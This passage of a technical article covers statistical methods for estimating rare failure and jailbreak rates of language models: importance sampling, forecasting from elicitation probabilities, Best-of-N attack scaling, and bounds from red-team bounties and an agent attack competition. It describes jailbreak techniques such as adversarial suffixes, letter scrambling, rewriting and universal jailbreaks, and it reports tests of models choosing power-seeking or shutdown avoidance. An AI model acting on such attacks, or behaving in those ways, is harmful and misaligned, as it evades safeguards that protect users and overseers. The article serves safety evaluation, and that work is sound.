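5. The reweighted failures give an estimate of the failure rate and a 99% confidence interval.

In the juggling template, the fraction 2/7 is one of 31 possible values for a blank, so it appears there in about 3% of problems at first. Problems with 2/7 in that blank account for 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. If the estimate of that share were correct in every round, about 55% of the problems would contain 2/7 after ten rounds.

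### Savings of up to 156 times

Kim and colleagues found similar concentrations in all three models they tested:

| Model | Value that causes most failures | Share of problems | Share of failures | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 part water in a ratio of sugar to water | 7% | 86% | Converts cups into teaspoons |
| gpt-oss-20b | The fraction 2/7 | 3% | 82% | Calculates 84 × 2/7 as 12 |
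| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | A field of 35 units | 11% | 81% | Gets 35 × 43 wrong |

The largest reduction in the number of problems needed was for Gemini on a template about harvesting fruit, with 16 answers per vote. Random testing needed 156 times as many problems to reach the same precision. The paper's measures of concentration imply that almost all of Gemini's failures on this template involved one multiplication, 35 × 43, which appears in only 150 of its 81,000 versions.

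Savings were usually much smaller than 156 times. Across the 52 combinations of model, template and number of votes that the paper reports with 10% defensive mixing, the median saving was about 2.8 times and the second-largest was 17 times. A few combinations showed no saving. With 30% mixing, the saving of 156 times fell to 85 times.

Majority voting contributes a lot to these results because it removes occasional mistakes and leaves the ones the model makes consistently. On the harvest problem, Gemini's failure rate fell from 0.87% with 4 answers per vote to 0.095% with 16, while the saving rose from almost nothing to a factor of 156. Most products give users a single answer, so users also see the occasional mistakes. Kim and colleagues accept that their method may work less well without voting. They count each problem as one inference, however many answers go into the vote, so a million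 tests with 16 answers each take 16 million model runs.

The savings are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose their settings using the reference failure rate, which they had already calculated. For each level of precision, they picked the most efficient number of problems per round, considering only settings whose 99% intervals contained that rate 98% to 100% of the time. Someone testing a new model would have to choose the settings without knowing the rate.

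The lowest failure rate measured in the paper was 1.7 × 10^-4, although its title refers to "five nines", a failure rate of 10^-5. For cases with no failures, the paper gives only an upper bound of 5.3 × 10^-6.

### Reusing stored answers

This bound comes from a million draws without a failure. At 99% confidence the number in the formula is 5.3 rather than 4.6, because the interval is two-sided and leaves only 0.5% for rates above it. To save money, the researchers generated between 16 and 40 answers to each of roughly 100,000 problems, then simulated each vote by drawing at random from these stored answers instead of generating new ones. A million draws therefore used each problem about ten times.

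Drawing the same stored answers again adds no information about the model. The stored problems cover nearly all versions of a template, so most of the uncertainty comes from the randomness of the model's answers rather than the choice of problems. With 40 stored answers per problem and 8 answers per vote, each problem gives five separate votes, for a total of 500,000. If all of them are correct, the bound is 5.3/500,000, or about 11 in a million. With 16 stored answers per problem and 16 per vote, each problem gives only one vote, and the bound is 53 in a million if all are correct.

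The published bound therefore seems two to ten times too low for a calculation that counts only votes. If nearly all the stored answers were individually correct, a wrong majority would be very unlikely and the answers might support a tighter bound, but deriving it would take a different calculation.

Reusing answers also weakens the paper's check of its confidence intervals. The reference failure rates came from a billion draws from the same stored answers. The check shows that the intervals usually contain the failure rate of the stored answers, which may differ from the model's.

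### When the search finds no failures

Kim and colleagues left 9 of the 27 model-template pairs out of their main comparison because 100,000 problems had produced no failures. These were the cases in which the models seemed most reliable. Until it finds a failure, the cross-entropy method leaves the sampling distribution unchanged, so it is equivalent to random testing. Even the largest setting, ten rounds of 100,000 problems, has a 37% chance of finding no failures if the failure rate is one in a million, and a 90% chance if the rate is one in 10 million.

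Engineers can often avoid this by measuring how close a system is to failing. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes the usual form of the method, which moves through a series of increasingly rare intermediate regions. For example, to estimate how often a bridge will collapse, an engineer can first look for loads that bend it by 5 centimetres, then by 10. A correct answer to an arithmetic problem, however, doesn't show how close the model came to a mistake.

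Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that many language model failures have this all-or-nothing form, as when an agent deletes important data. They also considered training another model to score how close an output is to failure, but that model would need examples of failures, which the tester lacks.

### Using the model's internals

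The numbers inside a language model can provide the missing measure of closeness. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses them to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token, given random input, which is a very simple kind of event. The paper tests models with one, two and four layers on eight types of random input, such as hexadecimal characters or English words.

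The model's internal score for the target token can rise long before that token ranks first, so a search can follow the score even if it has not yet produced the event. Wu and Hilton used gradients, which show how changing each input token would affect this score. One of their methods chooses the token at each position independently, favouring tokens that raise the score. Another changes the input one token at a time in a random walk that favours high scores, so it can also find tokens that raise the score only in combination. Both methods then reweight the results.

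Another method estimates the probability that a random input makes the model produce a target token, without finding a single input that does. It records the model's internal activations just before the output for n random inputs, and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part gives n² artificial records, or about 4 billion from 65,536 inputs. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. It can be wrong because uncorrelated parts are not necessarily independent.

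Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. The true probabilities, which Wu and Hilton measured by running the model on more than 4 billion random inputs, lay between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Importance sampling was the most accurate overall, followed by the method that recombines activations, and both beat random testing. The search that treats positions independently did better on the smaller models, while the random walk did better on the larger ones.

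Wu and Hilton still saw a reason to develop methods that don't search for failures. For example, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that code as zero. Treating the output as random immediately gives a good estimate, 2^-256.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and inputs as Wu and Hilton and found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not know in practice.

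Parulekar and Liu instead split the rare event into a series of more common ones. Their method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, generates similar ones, and repeats this with a higher threshold. If each of nine steps has a 10% chance, the overall probability is 10^-9. The method was often more accurate than recombining activations, which tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an overestimate may still be preferable in a cautious safety audit.

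The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, has since turned to simpler networks. A summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes the center's conjecture that an algorithm using a network's structure can always estimate a quantity at least as well as random sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports success for simple networks with random weights. Trained language models are much harder because their weights don't come from a known distribution.

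### Rare answers to a single prompt

Wu and Hilton's experiments covered only single tokens, chosen without random sampling. Several later methods handle full answers. They keep the prompt fixed and apply importance sampling to the model's output to estimate the prompt's elicitation probability. The tester can calculate the weights exactly because the model gives a probability for every answer.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made an unsafe version of a model by shifting its internal activations towards those that accompany harmful answers. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Estimating probabilities of around 10^-4 this way took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

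They also tested how often ordinary sampling eventually produces a harmful answer. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training a copy of the model to produce them more often. The training uses a separate signal that rises smoothly as the event becomes more likely, so it needs no examples of the event. For certain tokens whose probability of appearing in the output was between 10^-7 and 10^-9, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, counting the training. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, on average 95% of estimates were within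 a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of building a second one. They periodically move their computing budget to the partly written answers that seem most likely to lead to the rare event.

An accurate result for one prompt is weak evidence about other prompts. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

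### Missing a second failing region

Importance sampling can give a precise but badly wrong estimate if the tester knows about only some of the failures. Suppose the shop's model also overpays on 1 in 100 refunds for orders paid partly with a gift card, and such refunds make up 0.1% of requests. These failures add 10^-5 to the failure rate, bringing the true rate to 2 × 10^-5. The tester doesn't know about them and runs 90,000 tests on foreign-currency refunds and 10,000 on random requests, which is 10% defensive mixing.

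The 10,000 random requests have about a 90% chance of containing no gift-card failure. In that case, the estimate will be about 10^-5, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 × 10^-5, which excludes the true rate. If one gift-card failure does appear, it adds 10 × 10^-5 to the estimate, bringing it to about 11 × 10^-5, more than five times the true rate. Over many repeated tests the estimates would average to the true rate, but almost every individual estimate would be well below or well above it.

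Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, saw it in code written by language models. They made security mistakes more frequent by reversing the effect of safety training, then reweighted the results. This worked well for short expressions, which could fail in only one way. Whole functions failed in several ways that the altered model didn't always reproduce, and the reweighted estimates were sometimes far from the true rate. Extrapolating from higher failure rates instead avoided these large errors.

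Defensive mixing limits how much one failure can change the estimate, but it doesn't guarantee that the tester will see the failure. If a share λ of n tests comes from the original distribution and none of the n tests fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

upper bound = 3 / (λ · n)

With 10% mixing, this bound is ten times weaker than the one from n random tests. In the shop's case, the 10,000 random requests show only that failures outside the known region occur in at most 3 in 10,000 requests. Lowering this bound to 10^-5 would take 300,000 random requests without such a failure. Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed to measure known kinds of failure, but ruling out unknown kinds takes as many random tests as before, unless the tester has another reason to believe that there are none.

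This danger was small in Kim and colleagues' experiments because they had run the models on nearly every version of each template and could compare the estimates with the results. A tester who can run a new system on nearly every version doesn't need importance sampling to find its failure rate.

### Inputs with unknown probabilities

To calculate the weight P(x)/S(x), the tester has to know how often each input occurs in use. Kim and colleagues knew this because they defined the templates themselves, and Wu and Hilton knew it because they drew every input token independently from a stated distribution. But nobody knows the probability that a user will begin a conversation with a particular paragraph.

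The shop can partly avoid this because it needs only the share of foreign-currency refunds in its traffic and a random sample of them from its records, not the probability of each request. But if the share is really 2% and the shop assumes 1%, the estimate will be half the true rate. The shop also has to sort the requests correctly and choose the categories before it knows where the failures are.

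For open conversation, Wu and Hilton suggested defining the input distribution with a separate generative model. A language model that imitates users would assign a probability to every message it writes, so the tester could calculate the weights. The resulting failure rate would apply to the imitated conversations. Failures on messages that the imitation almost never produces would barely affect the estimate, even if real users often sent such messages.

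## Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A tester who runs 1,000 prompts will probably miss a failure that only one prompt in 100,000 causes. They can still try to forecast it by measuring how close the 1,000 prompts came to causing a failure, then extending the trend to larger numbers of prompts.

### What a passed test leaves out

Suppose a model usually refuses two prompts that ask for dangerous instructions. The elicitation probability is one in a billion for the first prompt and 1 in 200 for the second. A test that runs each prompt once will almost always record two passes. The elicitation probabilities show that the second prompt is far more dangerous, because a user who repeats it a few hundred times will probably get the instructions.

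*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast failures that haven't occurred yet. If the unwanted output is one particular sentence, the tester can calculate its elicitation probability without sampling any answers, by multiplying the probabilities the model gives for each token in the sentence. This takes only one run of the model over the text, even if the result is one in a trillion.

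### A straight line through the ten highest scores

The method has four steps:

1. The tester draws m prompts at random from the operational profile and measures the elicitation probability p of each.
2. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and can take any value, so converting a forecast score back always gives a probability between 0 and 1.
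3. They take the ten highest scores. In a set of 1,000 prompts, the highest score marks the top 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest marks the top 1 in 100.
4. They fit a straight line to these scores against log n, where the score marks the top 1 in n, and extend the line to larger n.

For example, suppose the top 1 in 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.0045% and the top 1 in 1,000 has 0.09%. The value of −log p falls from 10.0 to 7.0, so it shrinks by a factor of 0.70. On a straight line it shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold:

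| Top 1 in | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10.0 | 0.0045% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 7.0 | 0.09% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.9 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.4 | 3% |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would very probably see no failure. According to the forecast, a set of 100,000 prompts would probably include one that fails about 3% of the time.

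The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the highest of the 1,000 probabilities had been half as large, the line through these two points would give 1% instead of 3%. If it had been twice as large, the line would give 8%. Fitting the line to all ten scores reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families of curves. For one of these, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose this family by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the error falls steadily as the logarithm of the computation grows. Like training, drawing more prompts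 and keeping the most dangerous one is a kind of search. These arguments make the straight line plausible, but don't prove it holds for a given model and set of prompts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each prompt tried to draw out one piece of information about the substance. The researchers measured how likely each of four Claude models was to answer with a particular sentence containing that information. They split the prompts into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000, which represented use after release. From each small set, they forecast the highest of these probabilities in the large set, which they call the worst-query risk.

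The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The baseline does worse because its shape depends mostly on ordinary prompts, which contain little information about the most dangerous ones. The method tends to forecast too high, which is safer than forecasting too low because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

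Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. This figure covers only forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, while the 72% figure includes evaluation sets as small as 100 prompts. A hundred thousand prompts allow only one 900-to-90,000 split without overlap, so each combination of substance and model can contribute at most one independent trial to the 86%.

On average, forecasts of the worst-query risk were wrong by a factor of about 47. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. The average error was below two percentage points in every setting, so most of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, such as one in a trillion instead of one in a billion.

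The researchers forecast two other quantities from the same line. One is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The other is the chance of at least one bad output if the model answers every prompt in the large set once, which can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many prompts. The table gives the average factor by which the forecasts were wrong:

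| Quantity | Straight line | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47 | 235 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one bad output | 19 | 330 |

No method could forecast the highest elicitation probability exactly, because it depends on which prompts users happen to send. Even if a tester knew exactly which prompts were in the top 1 in 100,000, a set of 100,000 prompts would have a 37% chance of containing none of them.

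In a second experiment, which involved no attackers, the researchers generated about 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice under any set of instructions were wrong by a factor of only about 1.15 on average. Most of these forecasts were easy because some instructions in the small sample already produced the bad choice more than half the time. When none did, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's choices on such questions may not match what it does in open-ended tasks.

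### When the tester has to sample whole answers

A developer usually wants to know how likely a model is to give dangerous information in any wording, rather than the probability of one particular sentence. There are too many possible wordings to add up all their probabilities, so the tester has to sample many answers to each prompt and count the bad ones.

Jones and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 answers per prompt when too few prompts produced any bad answer. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when they assumed it would not rise above the highest probability in the small set of prompts. When the highest probability rose from below 50% in the small set to above 50% in the large one, they correctly forecast this 75% of the time.

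Sampling each prompt many times removes much of the method's savings in test runs. Taking 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts requires 100,000 runs, enough to try 100,000 different prompts once each. The forecast is still useful if prompts are hard to write, or if the developer wants to know whether some prompts fail repeatedly.

Sampling also can't measure very small probabilities. In the worked example, the most dangerous of 1,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.09%, so 100 answers to it would usually contain no failure. The tenth most dangerous would fail once in about 22,000 answers. If a prompt's sample contains no failures, its estimated probability is zero, which has no finite score, so the tester can't place it on the line. The sampled version therefore needs prompts that already fail fairly often. The researchers suggest spending fewer samples on prompts that are clearly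 not among the most dangerous, and using importance sampling for the rest.

### How attack success grows with repeated attempts

An attacker may also try the same request repeatedly. In a Best-of-N attack, the attacker makes N attempts, usually with small random changes to the wording, and succeeds if any attempt works. The attack success rate at N attempts is the share of harmful requests on which the attacker succeeds.

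In 2024, Hughes and colleagues found a regular pattern in this rate. The negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts:

−log(success rate at N) ≈ a · N^(−b)

When the success rate is close to 100%, the left side nearly equals the share of requests that no attempt has broken yet. This share falls more and more slowly because the easiest requests break first. Reliability growth models show the same slowdown when developers fix the most active faults first.

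Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that the obvious way to forecast, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of both sides, often works badly. The points on the curve aren't independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and some are much noisier than others. The fitted line sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

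The curve may also be the sum of two power laws. Suppose the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is 0.8 · N^(−0.8) + 0.02 · N^(−0.1). A straight line on log-log axes through the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts that about 0.08% of requests remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts. The true share is about 0.8%, and almost all of it comes from the second term, which contributed little to the early values.

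### The Beta model

A more principled forecast starts with how θ, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, varies between requests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) showed that a power law follows if θ has a beta distribution, the family of curves used earlier for success rates. Kazdan and colleagues fitted this distribution directly to the number of successes on each request. A few months later, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* introduced a similar method called SABER.

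In SABER, the distribution has two parameters, α and β, and its density is proportional to θ^(α−1) · (1−θ)^(β−1). A request with success probability θ survives N independent attempts with probability (1−θ)^N. Averaging this over the distribution gives the unbroken share, and for large N the result is approximately

success rate at N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent α depends on how many requests have success probabilities close to zero. If many do, α is small and the unbroken share falls slowly. The paper says at one point that risk grows quickly when α is small, but its formula implies the opposite.

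The tester makes n attempts on each request and finds the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. They can then use the success rate measured at n attempts in place of the constant:

success rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success rate at n) · (n/N)^α

Suppose 60% of requests break within 100 attempts, leaving 40% unbroken, and the fitted exponent is 0.4. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.40. That leaves 16% unbroken, so the forecast success rate at 1,000 attempts is 84%.

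The researchers tested this on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two target models and two scorers. They made 10,000 attempts on each request to establish the true rates, then forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts from samples of 100. The average error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate.

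The baseline does badly because it treats a request with no successes as permanently safe. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts all fail, but a 99% chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds. The Beta model allows for such requests even when none of their sampled attempts succeeded.

The model also explains why the ranking of attacks can change as attempts increase. The table shows the three attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with one of the scorers. The rates for a single attempt are calculated from the fitted parameters, and the rates for 1,000 attempts are measured.

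| Attack | Exponent α | 1 attempt | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, which adds a machine-written ending | 0.16 | 27% | 75% |
| Text augmentation, which scrambles letters | 0.37 | 15% | 93% |
| Jailbreak-R1, which rewrites the request | 0.99 | 20% | 99.97% |

Scrambling letters is much less likely than ADV-LLM to succeed on the first attempt, but more likely to have succeeded by 15 attempts. A developer who compared the two after a single attempt would underestimate the danger of the simpler attack.

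The savings in these experiments were modest. Making 100 attempts on each of 159 requests takes 15,900 runs, and making 1,000 takes 159,000. At 1 cent per run, excluding the attack and the scorer, that is $159 instead of $1,590. Forecasting would save much more at a million attempts, but the experiments provide no evidence that it works at that scale. Kazdan and colleagues note a similar limit in their own tests, which couldn't check success probabilities below about 1 in 10,000.

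### What 100 attempts leave open

The Beta model passed a statistical test of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations. Where it failed, the researchers often found too many requests that almost always or almost never broke for the model to fit. But even a good fit to 100 attempts is weak evidence about requests that would need thousands. Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n attempts per request generally can't determine the success rate at more than n attempts, however many requests the tester tries. Different distributions of θ can produce exactly the same results up to n attempts but different results beyond that.

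If R(n) is the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts, then without any assumption about the distribution, the share after N attempts lies between

R(n)^(N/n) and R(n)

In the example with 60% success at 100 attempts, R(100) is 0.4. Even before allowing for sampling error, the success rate at 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 60%, if the unbroken requests were permanently safe, to 99.99%, if every request had the same 0.9% chance of breaking on each attempt. SABER's forecast of 84% falls within this range, and its exact value depends on the choice of a beta distribution.

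Counting the successes on each request can narrow the range. Singh and Singh used records of a Llama model that made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. Someone who knew the exact distribution of results from 16 attempts per problem could place the share of problems with no correct answer in 1,000 attempts between 0.003% and 7.6%. With 64 attempts, the range would be 3.1% to 3.2%. These ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar problems, so a real test with 128 of them would leave more uncertainty.

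A Beta forecast can also be far outside the plausible range. In another set of 127 problems, the model solved one problem only 13 times in 10,000 attempts and all the others more than 20% of the time. After 1,000 attempts, the hard problem still has a 27% chance of being unsolved, so on average 0.2% of the set remains unsolved. The Beta forecast was 0.001%, more than 85 times below the lowest value that Singh and Singh considered plausible. A beta distribution is a smooth curve and can't represent one isolated hard problem.

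In SABER's basic model, every request eventually breaks, so the success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase. The paper also describes a variant in which a fixed share of requests never breaks. If this share were 20% in the earlier example, the forecast at 1,000 attempts would fall from 84% to 72%. The tester would have to estimate the share from the same results, and 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a request that never breaks from one that breaks once in 100,000 attempts.

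### When almost no attempt succeeds

The true success rate at 1,000 attempts was between 72% and 100% in all 12 of SABER's tests. A developer who wants to claim very high reliability needs forecasts for cases where nearly every attempt fails.

The large-N formula, and the version of it that starts from a measured success rate, are accurate only when the number of attempts, N, is much larger than β. Suppose α is 0.4 and β is 4,000, so that an average attempt succeeds once in 10,000 times. At 1,000 attempts, the exact Beta model gives a success rate of 8.5%. The large-N formula gives −74%, which is impossible, and the version that starts from the measured rate at 100 attempts gives 61%. The paper corrects the first formula by replacing N with N + β + (α−1)/2, which recovers the 8.5%.

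The correction doesn't make up for the lack of data. In this example, 100 attempts on each of 159 requests would produce fewer than two successes on average, which is too few to estimate two parameters. About a fifth of such tests would produce no successes at all. The best-fitting distribution would then put every request at a success probability of zero, and SABER would forecast 0% for any number of attempts, giving no more warning than the baseline it was meant to replace.

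### A warning or a guarantee

A guarantee has to hold for every tail compatible with the test results, not just the one that fits best. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes a model fail. A random set of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing none of these. In that case, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and the line through them may be straight. But there is an 86% chance that at least one of 100,000 prompts in use contains the phrase. A forecast from the line would miss these failures, while the rule of three would still give a valid upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate, because it makes no assumption about the tail.

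A low forecast therefore can't replace the upper bound from random testing. SABER's confidence intervals don't change this, because they cover the uncertainty in estimating α but not the possibility that the beta distribution is the wrong model. An assessor could count a low forecast as some evidence of safety if they knew how often such forecasts had been wrong for similar models and prompts.

A high forecast is much more useful. If the line predicts that one prompt in 100,000 will fail 3% of the time, the developer has good reason to look for such prompts or delay the release, even if the true figure might be 1% or 8%. A false alarm leads to some extra testing. Jones and colleagues also propose forecasting while a product is in use, treating the highest elicitation probability seen so far as a sign of how close the model is to a serious failure.

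They expect forecasts for billions of queries to need only slightly more extrapolation than their experiments did. This seems too optimistic, because going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extending the line over six factors of ten, and their experiments covered at most three. A developer can check part of this extrapolation by running 10,000 or 100,000 new prompts and seeing whether the highest scores stay on the line.

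Such checks help only if the prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the distribution changes, and SABER's fitted parameters apply only to the chosen requests, attack, model and scorer. Both methods also treat attempts as independent draws, so their forecasts don't cover an attacker who learns from each refusal.

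## Testing against people who search for failures

Suppose a model fails on one of 10^30 equally likely inputs, and fails on that one every time. Its failure rate is 10^-30. A tester who had run a billion random tests every second since the Big Bang would have had about a 1 in 2,300 chance of finding that input. But anyone who finds it can use it as often as they like and post it online for others.

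The bounds from random testing hold for inputs drawn from the operational profile. An attacker replaces this profile with one of their own. If A(x) is the probability that the attacker sends input x, and q(x) is its elicitation probability, then

attacker's success rate = sum over all inputs x of A(x) · q(x)

An attacker who knows the worst input can send only that input, so their success rate equals the highest q(x) of any input. Random testing can't put a useful limit on that maximum, since a tester would have to try practically every input. In practice, attackers are limited by the work it takes to find a bad input, so a bound on their success has to be expressed in terms of that work.

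### A bound in hours of search

In red teaming, people try to make a system fail on purpose. They are usually adaptive attackers, who choose each input in the light of the answers to earlier ones. Their prompts aren't independent, but hours of search can take the place of tests in the rule of three. Suppose testers of a certain skill find successful attacks at a constant rate of d per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is e^(−d·T), which equals 5% when d is about 3/T. With 95% confidence, T hours without a success therefore show that

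discovery rate ≤ 3/T per hour

After 3,000 hours of attack without a success, the upper bound on the success rate is one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 100,000 hours of attack would produce about 100 successes. A product with 100 million users receives that many hours of attack if one user in 1,000 spends an hour trying to break it.

The first success may matter more than the other 99, because the attacker can share it. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that 100,000 hours of attack have at most a 1 in 10 chance of producing any success. This takes about 2.8 million hours of testing without a successful attack, or 1,400 working years. The testing must last 28 times as long as the period it covers, the same ratio that made it infeasible to show by testing that a popular service would probably go a year without failure.

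### Anthropic's test of its classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of filters that Anthropic trained to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 per report.

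The testers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it earned at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards, and a complete success required all ten answers to count. None of the 113 reports showed a complete success, although nine contained answers to more than six questions. Anthropic estimated that the testers spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

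The upper bound is one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours if participants spent 4,720 hours in total, and one per 1,080 hours if they spent 3,242. Even 3,242 could be too high, because Anthropic calibrated the estimate on participants' self-reported hours.

The result also depends on whether the requirement covers only the filters or the whole system. One report seemed to succeed on all ten questions, but Anthropic traced this to an error in how it had deployed the filters and didn't count it against them. That is reasonable for judging the filters, but a real attacker could have used the error too. If the requirement covers the whole system, the report counts as one failure, and the bound rises to 4.7/T, or about one failure per 1,000 hours.

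The programme paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour. At that rate, 2.8 million hours would cost about $57 million. Automated attackers could cost less per hour, but the bound would then apply only to attackers no better than the automated ones.

### Later versions of the same defence

The system in this test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it wasn't a usable product. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested four later systems that each refused less than 0.1%. They used eight questions and counted a serious success when an attack answered more than five of them in enough detail. The 95% intervals in the table follow from the counts:

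| System | Serious successes | Queries | Successes per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for inputs and outputs | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two filters in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Final production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the first system got it to answer all eight questions. This system had the same basic design as the one that survived the original programme but refused far fewer requests. The earlier clean result evidently didn't carry over to it, which is another reason to restart the count after a change.

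Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as the most robust of the four, but the counts support this only weakly. If the first and final systems were equally easy to break, and testers found 14 serious attacks on the two together, there would be a 15% chance that at most one of those attacks was on the final system.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. This gives an upper bound on the rate of discovery of one per 580 hours, which is weaker than the bound for the original prototype because the test was shorter. The final system could be much harder to break than this, but showing that would take more testing.

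### When an hour of testing doesn't count as an hour of attack

The bound of 3/T depends on three doubtful assumptions: that the discovery rate is constant, that future attackers are no more skilled than the testers, and that attackers don't learn from each other.

A constant rate means that a tester's first hour is as likely to produce a success as their hundredth. But the one universal jailbreak against the single exchange filter took 100 hours to find, and the four against the earlier system took 27 hours on average. In the original programme, the active participants averaged about 26 hours each. If an attack takes 100 hours of continuous work, most of them could not have found it. Suppose only five participants searched for 100 hours. Their five failures show only that such a search succeeds less than 45% of the time, whereas assuming a constant rate over all 4,720 hours gives a bound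 of about 6%.

Results for the system with two filters in sequence suggest that the attackers' skill matters. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for it in 569,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with considerable effort and automated tools. The programme's result was accurate for its participants, but a developer would have been wrong to apply it to all attackers.

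When attackers share methods, the number of hours spent searching for a failure is a poor measure of danger. They don't have to start from zero, and once one of them succeeds, the rest can skip the search. They can also use work done on other models, as a large public competition in 2025 showed.

### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition that the company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025 with sponsorship from AISI and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models acting as agents in 44 simulated workplaces, trying to make the models break a stated policy, for example by disclosing private data or making a forbidden purchase. Automated judges scored the attempts, and experts from the British and American AI safety institutes decided appeals.

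The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. The results include several very different success rates:

| What the figure counts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Successes among all 1.8 million attempts | 3.4% |
| Successes per user session | 12.7% |
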